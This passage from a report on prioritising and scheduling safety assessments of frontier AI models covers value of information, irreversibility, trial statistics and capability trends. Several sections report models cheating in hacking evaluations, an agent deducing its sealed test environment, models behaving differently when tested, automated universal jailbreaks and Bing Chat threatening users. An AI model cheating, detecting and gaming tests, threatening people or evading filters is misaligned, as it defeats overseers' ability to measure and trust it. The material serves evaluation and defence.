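A test is not justified if nothing can reduce the uncertainty, even when the dispute straddles the break-even point. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) uses a die to distinguish randomness from ignorance. Nobody can know which face will come up, but a person who has seen only three of the faces can learn more by looking at the others. The two kinds of uncertainty can produce the same probability but call for different treatment. Suppose everyone accepts that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, because that is roughly how often a capable criminal group would happen to take an interest in it. No test before release can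 reveal whether one will. Suppose instead that the 5% comes from a disputed theory about what would-be attackers lack. The theory has a 20% chance of being right. If it is right, the chance of disaster is 25%, and otherwise it is zero. A study that settled whether the theory is right would be worth 3.5.

Lohn thinks ignorance is the main kind of uncertainty about catastrophic AI risks and will remain so for some time. If so, assessing these risks is more useful than assessing an ordinary hazard with the same average probability, provided someone can design a study that reduces the ignorance.

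### Damage that grows faster than its cause

Uncertainty can also increase the expected damage from a risk. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down several hospitals, and the damage grows with the square of the number closed because each closure leaves patients with fewer places to go. If analysts know that an attack would close three hospitals, the damage is 9 units. If they think it would close either one or five, with equal chances, the average number is still three, but the average damage is 13. An assessor who uses only the average number of closures would therefore underestimate the expected damage.

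Climate economists have argued about this for years. In William Nordhaus's DICE model, one of the most widely used models of climate policy, losses depend on temperature and its square (Cai, 2025, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*). Martin Weitzman thought this gave implausibly low damage at high temperatures, and he proposed a steeper curve on which 6°C of warming would destroy half of the world's output. His curve greatly raises the estimated harm from each additional ton of carbon dioxide, although it makes little difference to the damage at temperatures near today's.

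Nobody has measured a comparable curve for AI, but there are reasons to expect a steep one where many systems depend on each other. For example, Kolt and colleagues describe power cuts that cause internet failures, which then cause more power cuts. Other kinds of damage level off. Once thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model, a few thousand more downloads may add little damage, and in that case uncertainty about the number of downloads lowers the average damage. Testers therefore need to ask how a harm would spread as well as how likely it is to start, and for some risks the first question will be more useful.

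### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

For some hazards, the average number of deaths per incident depends mostly on events that almost never happen. Suppose that every incident of a certain kind kills at least one person, one in ten kills at least ten, one in a hundred kills at least a hundred, and so on up to the world population of about 8 billion. Half of these incidents would kill no more than two people, but the average would be about 24 deaths, and incidents with more than a million deaths would account for over 40% of that average. A database of a thousand incidents would almost certainly contain none that deadly.

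A distribution has a "fat tail" when the chance of an outcome shrinks slowly as the outcome gets more extreme. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008) showed that tails can be fat simply because analysts are unsure of their model. If an analyst knows that outcomes follow a bell curve and knows how spread out it is, a result at least five standard deviations above the average has a chance of about one in 3.5 million. If the analyst has to estimate the spread from four observations, a standard Bayesian calculation puts that chance at about one in 270. More data makes the tail thinner, but never as thin as if the analyst knew the spread.

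Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that losses hurt more and more as people approach having nothing. Under the conditions of the resulting "dismal theorem", the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite. Society should then be willing to give up almost anything to make the catastrophe slightly less likely, and an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits no longer works.

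Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the shape of the uncertainty and on how strongly society dislikes risk. For example, if the worst possible loss is finite, the expected loss is finite too. In the invented example above, the average stays at 24 because losses cannot exceed the world population. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its particular mathematics, and he did not insist on the infinite result.

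Nordhaus has the stronger argument about the theorem itself, and an infinite expected loss would be useless for setting priorities. If biological weapons and loss of control both had an infinite expected loss, nobody could say which to assess first. But two simpler ideas still hold when analysts have little data and doubt their model. They should expect the tail to be fatter than in their best estimate, and they should not treat a record of small incidents as evidence about large ones.

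### Harm that nobody can undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as destroying a natural environment to build on it. They showed that if better information is on the way, it is worth giving something up to keep the choice open. Economists call this the **option value** of waiting. Even a decision-maker who has no dislike of risk and cares only about average outcomes should count it.

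Suppose the developer is considering publishing the model for anyone to download, and there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. Publishing now has an expected value of 4.5, which is better than never publishing. But the developer could instead wait a year and learn whether the model is dangerous. A safe model would then be worth 8 instead of 10, so waiting and publishing only if the model is safe has an expected value of 7.6 (95% of 8), which is better than either alternative.

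That advantage comes entirely from learning. If the developer learned nothing during the year and then published anyway, it would expect only 2.6. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, applies this to proposals for a pause in AI development and concludes that the case for a pause depends on learning about harms during it.

The advantage also depends on the decision being irreversible. Suppose the developer offers the model as a hosted service and can withdraw it after losing 10 if it turns out to be dangerous. Releasing it now would then be worth 9, so there would be no reason to wait. Assessment before release is most urgent when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

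Climate models give some idea of how large the effect can be. Cai reports that adding five irreversible changes that can trigger one another, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, raised the estimated cost of emitting carbon nearly eightfold. In models with one such change, the cost falls sharply once that change has begun, because it can no longer be prevented. Similarly, an assessment of whether an AI model is too dangerous to publish loses most of its value once the model is published.

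### Learning before or during adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is mildly reassuring. If μ is the probability that there will be a disaster and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, the belief falls over time as follows:

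rate of change of μ = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now is greater than the loss it should expect from a disaster:

αN − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)N / (ρ − g_N)]

Here O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. α is the sector's suitability for the new technology, δ is the damage the sector would suffer, and η is the chance that it could not switch back.

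Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20% chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector could not switch back. They assumed damage of one to five times a sector's output. On these assumptions, the estimated chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The sectors with the least to lose should adopt first, and adoption by all sectors takes about 40 years.

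A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly if its potential damage is large. Raising its growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% a year extends the optimal time to full adoption from about 40 years to almost 60. This is because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it, and because fast growth makes the distant future matter so much that little is lost by a short delay. Uncertainty about the damage also lengthens the delay, since any chance of large damage justifies more caution, even if the expected damage is small.

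The exact number of years deserves little weight, because small changes in two uncertain rates can move it by decades. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss is worth 500 times its first year's cost if the growth rate is 3.8%, but only about 71 times if it is 2.6%. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises the more practical problem of how to estimate the damage before any has occurred. The more useful lesson is that private firms, which count only the part of the damage that falls on them, adopt too early and may start with the wrong uses. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. An outside assessor should look hardest at uses like this, because the developer has the least reason to examine them.

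The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few people use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much this assumption matters. If harms appear only when people use a system, society learns nothing about them by waiting, and it may be worth releasing the system sooner to find out.

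Suppose the release example has two periods, with a payoff in each of 10 if the model is safe or −100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 15%. If everyone uses the model in the first period, the developer expects to lose 6.5 but learns whether the model is dangerous. It then continues only if the model is safe, which adds an expected 8.5. The expected total is 2, so the developer should release the model, although it should not for a single period. If people could not stop using the model, the developer would expect to lose another 6.5 in the second period and should not release it to everyone. At lower risks, a partial release can still make sense even if users could never give the model up. For example, if the chance of danger is 10% and the chance of noticing the danger equals the share of people using the model, the best first step is a release to about 45% of users.

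Gans compares the best speed of adoption with what it would be if nobody could learn more about the technology. An optimist here is someone who would adopt it without further information.

| How people learn about the harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In laboratory tests, or simply with time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

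Which row applies depends on the harm. Gans notes that laboratory tests work poorly when the effect depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, but it might also give them new and more personal ways to learn, and a short trial would miss much of this. For an engineered pathogen, the first evidence from real use might be an epidemic. Developers can learn about harms like those to students through a gradual and reversible release, so they need to spend their scarce time before release on harms like the pathogen.

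### The case against putting speculative risks first

Rankings based on severity and uncertainty tend to favour dangers that nobody has seen. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that a focus on human extinction distracts from harms that people can observe today, and that readers should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. The concern about distraction is reasonable, because testers who spend a month on loss of control cannot spend it on anything else. However, the argument conflates the urgency of acting on a harm with the value of getting more information about it. An observed harm can be the most urgent one to act on and still be a low priority for assessment. If a developer already knows that its chatbot often gives bad medical advice, it needs to fix the chatbot, and another measurement would add little.

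Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise a deeper objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to justify an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters can use the record of similar events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. They can use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Or they can rely on judgement, which produces estimates that differ by orders of magnitude.

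A good track record in other forecasts does not show that the third method works for rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing that the other forecaster was better would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and around a trillion with another. So there may be no practical way to tell who exaggerates rare dangers.

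Narayanan and Kapoor also compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. Finite losses can raise the same problem, because a claim of a large enough disaster can justify stopping a release however unlikely the disaster is. If someone claims that a dangerous model would cause 1 billion units of harm instead of 100, the break-even probability falls from 9% to one in 100 million, and a one-in-a-million guess is then enough to stop the release.

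Setting testing priorities by the value of information gives some protection against this. In that example, the odds of danger are about 100 times the break-even level, and passing the test described earlier would divide them by only 4.5. The developer would withhold the model whatever the result, so the test would be pointless. A vast but very unlikely harm therefore gets priority for testing only if a test is strong enough to change the decision. This does not settle whether such a claim should stop a release.

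Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay replied that if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high. The reply is correct, but it doesn't support any particular restriction.

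Neither side has much reason to oppose assessment. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call reducing uncertainty "a first-rate policy goal". They also favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the institute, recommends better screening of synthetic DNA orders and better tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. If a measure like this is worthwhile under every credible estimate, policymakers need not wait for a test before adopting it. It may also reduce the need for testing. Gans finds that the more a planner invests in limiting harm, the less the planner gains from learning how to avoid it.

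### How much evidence should come before action

The same disagreement appears in debates about regulation. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that the evidence for the risks behind a "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard. They called for research into marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a similar position when he vetoed an AI safety bill, saying that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence.

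Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the existing evidence is biased, so requiring a high standard of evidence will lead policymakers to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily count a model's openly prejudiced statements, but find it harder to detect subtle associations that remain after training has removed those statements.

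A good record can mislead as well. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986. A vehicle with a 7% chance of failure on each flight would complete nine in a row about half the time, so those successes were weak evidence of safety.

Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They also object that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. This is a reason to read the article with care, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. Their stronger point is that, without a duty to investigate and report, a company that looks for problems may be worse off than one that does not. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents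 in court.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules limit how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Weak evidence may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to introduce process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of the most capable models, risk assessments by independent third parties, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

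The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues object to highly committal policy without strong evidence, but they also ask for evaluations, monitoring and incident reports. Casper and colleagues complain that this proposal gives regulators no particular role. Kapoor and Narayanan set a higher bar for measures that restrict activity before any harm has appeared, restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal government procedures. But they consider voluntary evaluations before release fairly mild, and accept that these could give defenders time to prepare.

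A simple calculation supports this compromise. If a precaution costs c and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above c/L. With a loss of 100, the threshold would be 0.1% for a reporting rule that costs 0.1 and prevents the whole loss, and 9% for a restriction that costs 9 and does the same. In practice a report prevents only part of a loss, and only if someone acts on it, so the threshold for reporting is higher than 0.1%. It is still reasonable to require much less evidence for a test than for a ban. Process rules also differ in how much they burden developers. Casper and colleagues consider the downside of registering a model practically negligible, but they count risk assessments among the measures that could burden developers most. A serious assessment takes skilled people away from other work, so someone still has to decide which assessments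 to do first.

### An order for assessment

A developer or regulator can put these considerations together in five steps:

1. Estimate how much harm the danger would cause if it were real, including how far the harm could spread.
2. Check what is reversible. If the developer can withdraw the model, count only the harm that would occur before it did so.
3. Work out the break-even probability for the decision, and see whether credible estimates fall on both sides of it or close to it.
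4. Estimate how often the available test would catch a real danger and how often it would flag a safe model, and use these figures to calculate what the test is worth.
5. Compare that value with the cost of the test, including the testers' time and any delay.

The next table applies the steps to four invented risks. In each case, the developer would give up a benefit of 10 by withholding the model or feature.

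| Risk | Loss if real | Break-even chance | Estimated chance | Value of a perfect test | Value of the available test | Weeks of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 9.9 | 6.9 | 4 |
| Hacking through a hosted service | 20 | 33% | 20% | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.9 | 0 | 6 |
| Bad medical advice | 30 | 25% | 90% | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

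The biological test comes first because it is worth about 1.7 per week of work, compared with 1.4 for the hacking test. The hacking test catches 90% of dangerous models and the biological test only 80%, but the developer can limit the losses from hacking by withdrawing the hosted service.

Loss of control is the most severe risk in the table, but the available test catches only 30% of dangerous models and flags 20% of safe ones, so no result from it would change the decision. A perfect test would be worth as much as one for biological weapons, so the testers should try to build a better test instead of running the one they have. The medical advice feature needs no further testing, because the developer already has enough evidence to withhold it until a fix is ready.

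These results depend on the estimates, so the developer should repeat the calculation with other credible figures. The biological test is worth something if the chance of danger is between about 0.12% and 4.3%. If most experts' estimates fall within that range, they can agree to run the test without agreeing on a number. When the figures are too weak for any calculation, the developer can still apply the rule roughly. It should set aside any test whose result could not change the developer's actions, then start with the most severe and least reversible of the remaining dangers, choosing the cheaper test where two seem equally important.

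## How much to test and how often

Once a developer has decided which dangers to assess first, it must choose how thoroughly to test for each one and when to repeat the tests. Splitting thoroughness into six choices that someone can count or describe makes it easier to plan the testing and check it afterwards. The examples here are for a developer worried about hacking.

| Choice | Light version | Heavy version |
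|---|---|---|
| Breadth: how many routes to harm | One kind of attack | Every kind the testers can list |
| Depth: how close to the real thing | Multiple-choice questions | Breaking into a simulated company network |
| Number of trials | One run per task | Hundreds of varied runs |
| Effort to draw out ability | A plain prompt | Good tools, further training and a large computing budget |
| Outside access | None | Independent testers working inside the company |
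| Frequency | Once, before release | During development and after release |

Developers differ in how much and how often they test. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, their methods depend partly on their resources, where they plan to deploy the model, and how capable they expect it to be. Expecting low capability is a weak reason to choose a light test, because the test is supposed to check that expectation. Breadth is often the weakest part of testing. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so a developer may run thousands of trials on a danger it happened to think of and none on one it missed.

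### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers send 300 harmful requests to a model and its filter blocks them all. The filter's failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%, because a true rate above 1% would produce at least one failure in 300 trials more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the trials alone can't show that.

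| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. If the developer then repairs the filter, it should, strictly speaking, restart the count from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

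The number of trials needed depends on how often people will use the model and how much harm one failure does. A few hundred may be enough if the failure is a chatbot occasionally swearing. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, 1,000 failures in ten million uses could be intolerable. Showing that the failure rate is much lower than that could take 3 million trials, and nobody can pay experts to grade that many.

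Layered safeguards can reduce the number of trials needed if they fail independently. If two such safeguards each fail at most 1% of the time, both fail together at most once in 10,000 attempts. Testers could then establish that limit with a few hundred trials on each safeguard instead of 30,000 trials on both together. But an attacker who disguises a request well enough to get past the model may get past the filter with the same disguise, so testers also have to attack both layers at once.

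### Why real tests show less than the formula suggests

The rule of three assumes that every trial is a fresh draw from real use. Repeated runs of one task are not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each of its tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an agent built on GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the repeats therefore added little. A standard correction gives the number of independent trials that the runs are worth:

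effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how strongly runs of the same task agree, from 0 to 1. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, ρ is two thirds, and six runs are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. With the same degree of agreement, a safety test with 300 runs spread over 50 prompts would be equivalent to roughly 69 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4% instead of the 1% that 300 independent trials would give. Testing fifty new prompts would usually be a better use of a tester's time than running the old ones again.

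Testers may also fail to draw out what a model can do. The **elicitation gap** is the difference between what a model showed in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools or further training. Retries alone can make this gap large. If a model succeeds at a hacking task 3% of the time, a tester who measures single attempts will report 3%, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found that standard limits on computing power distort results in a similar way. Raising those limits changed the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. Because the apparent rate of improvement also changed, assessors can't simply add a fixed correction to every score.

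Testers will also overestimate what a model can do if they count cheating as success. AISI found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

Trials reveal less about real use if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. In one AISI experiment, researchers ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sealed test environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this may well be able to tell that it is being tested. If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does, only 30 of 300 clean trials carry any information about real use, so the bound is 10%. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound, however many trials the testers run.

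Usually nobody knows that share. Testers can make tests more like real tasks, search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and compare its test results with its behaviour after release. The comparison is the most convincing method, but it comes too late for irreversible harms.

The formula is least useful against adversaries, who do not send random requests. Suppose a filter fails on one request in 10,000. A program that sends 10,000 varied requests has a 63% chance of finding a failure, and its owner can then reuse the same trick. AISI has built an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that produces "universal" attacks, which work for many different requests, on the best-defended systems. For safeguards against determined attackers, testers would do better to report the time, money and skill needed to find the first working attack than the percentage of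 requests that got through.

### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it can no longer separate them. If one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 98, the difference could easily be chance. The second model might also be far more capable, but the test is too easy to measure by how much. Saturation is a particular problem for safety because developers often use tests to rule out a danger. A low score on a hard test is decent evidence that a model can't do something, but once a model scores near the top, the test can't measure how much more it can do.

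METR's work on time horizons shows how this happens. A model's 50% **time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. For each model, METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In its simplest form:

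P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

where t is the time a human expert takes, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls.

The curve's accuracy depends on the tasks near h, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that the results were becoming more sensitive to analysts' choices. Fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that collection were unreliable.

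Harder tests are expensive to build. If two specialists attempted each of 50 32-hour tasks, they would use 3,200 hours of skilled work before any model had tried them. Developers therefore need to start building the next test while their models still score differently on the current one. If they wait until the current test is saturated, they will have to judge at least one model without a useful measurement.

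### How quickly results go out of date

If ability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. METR's original data showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's news report *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot before its latest update. That update added much longer tasks and still showed exponential growth in some abilities.

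| Time since the last test | Growth if ability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |

A developer that was comfortable testing every six months at the slower pace would have to test about every three and a half months at the faster pace to allow the same growth between tests. The time a test takes to run counts towards the gap.

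These figures show ability nearly tripling in six months across successive models. An unchanged model gains ability more slowly, as people find better prompts and connect it to better tools. The developer's next model is therefore more likely to exceed the abilities found in an old assessment.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of four months, a shift of that size equals nearly five months of progress.

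An error of this size can make a schedule useless. Suppose a developer plans a full assessment when its models reach a horizon of 48 hours. If the current model is at 12 hours, two more doublings will take about eight months. If it is at 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, the developer has more than a year. If it is at 66 hours, the assessment is already overdue. A developer in this position should base its schedule on the high end of the interval, because assessing too early usually does much less harm than assessing too late.

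Forecasts do little to narrow the range. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative.

The length of tasks that models can complete is a reasonable proxy for their hacking ability, which METR's tasks partly cover. AISI has separately found that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own doubles every few months, and that the pace has increased. Task length is much more loosely linked to the risk from biological weapons. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration in AI progress mainly in measures of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. Models do worse where success depends on judgement.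 When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong argument against using the horizon to measure what AI can do in an ordinary job, but a weaker one against using the trend to schedule tests, because an attacker's task, like METR's, may be well defined and have a clear sign of success, such as getting into a server.

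Successive doublings of a model's time horizon also don't represent equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The same horizon can mean different levels of danger, depending on how reliable the model needs to be. If b is 1 in the formula above, a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours has an 80% horizon of 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 12 minutes. A criminal who can retry a break-in all night may be satisfied with 50% reliability, but someone who gets one chance with scarce materials needs more. A developer should therefore use the horizon to decide when to reassess the model, then rely on tests of the particular danger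 to decide what to do.

### Ways to set the schedule

**Training compute** is the simplest basis for deciding which models need an assessment, and a reasonable one, but it is a poor guide to how thorough the assessment should be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to models above 10^26. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, and it is hard to dispute afterwards. However, it becomes less informative as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a model trained with one eighth of the threshold amount could match an earlier model trained right at the threshold. A training threshold also misses ability that comes from computing power spent while the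 model is in use.

Some developers have used growth in compute since the last assessment to decide when to reassess a model. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar work. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to assess its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

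Tests at **calendar intervals** happen even if nobody notices a change. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, a signatory updates its report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Anthropic's February 2026 policy moved to risk reports every three to six months. The choice within that range matters because, at a doubling time of four months, a three-month interval allows growth by a factor of 1.7 and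 a six-month interval allows growth by a factor of 2.8.

**Triggers during development** cover changes between scheduled dates. Under the Code, signatories should run lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, such as those based on time, training compute, development stage or who has access. A full assessment must come before release at the latest. The case for earlier tests has become stronger. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially as risks now emerge during development. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write its own code is already exposed to that model's faults. AISI plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, and does not want to impose requirements.

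Outside testers have mostly examined models through external interfaces before release, so they see little of how the models are used internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposes giving independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Continuous assessment would suit a fast-changing model better than a single visit, but evaluators who work inside a company for months may find it harder to stay independent of it.

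**Screening** saves effort when a developer produces many versions. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework combines automated tests that can run often with "deep dives" that check what they find. Suppose a developer produces 20 versions in a year, of which two are dangerous. A deep study takes eight weeks of work, so studying every version would take 160. A one-week screen that flags 95% of dangerous versions and 30% of safe ones would cut the total to about 78. A dangerous version that the screen misses never gets a deep study, so a screen should flag too much rather than too little. But if the screen is saturated, so that all 20 versions reach the level that triggers a deep study, the developer does 180 weeks of work, 20 more than without the screen.

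AISI has also had to ration its effort, and in its first year it concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best then available.

**Lighter treatment for similar models** is sensible when a new version barely differs from an old one. The Code allows it if the new model scores at most negligibly higher than an assessed model on light benchmarks and no known differences would raise the risk. Such a model does not need independent external testing. But equal scores on a saturated benchmark are poor evidence of equal ability. Small gains can also accumulate. If a developer compares each version only with the one before and accepts a 5% gain as negligible, ability can grow by 63% over ten versions without a full assessment. Developers should therefore always compare a new version with the last model that was fully assessed.

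The best schedule is probably to test whenever the model, its tools or its users change substantially, and after a fixed number of months even if they haven't. Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets a minimum number of trials. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. For this arrangement to work, developers need to disclose the six choices in the table at the start of this section along with the results, because otherwise a regulator can confirm that a test took place on time but not whether it could have found anything.

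### The costs of testing too much

More testing is not always safer, because it takes up the time of people who could be building harder tests. METR's standard evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day. It takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Staff who see alarms at most releases may begin to dismiss them, including real ones. Requiring a second, independent test after each alarm reduces the problem but adds work.

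Delay also has drawbacks. AISI found that two recent models that anyone can download matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a developer spends six months testing a hosted model, attackers may be able to download a similar one by then.

Some tests are themselves dangerous. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the evaluations. It was able to resume most of its work by the start of October. Realism makes a test more informative, but here it also made the test more harmful, so the most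 realistic tests need their own risk assessment.

Developers can reduce wasted testing by setting a stopping rule before they start. AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps running tests where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. A developer can add a value-of-information rule and stop when no likely result would change its decision. After 3,000 clean trials of a filter, another 3,000 would lower the upper bound on its failure rate only from 0.1% to 0.05%. The developer would probably learn more by giving a skilled attacker a few days to break the filter.

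## Finding dangers that have never occurred

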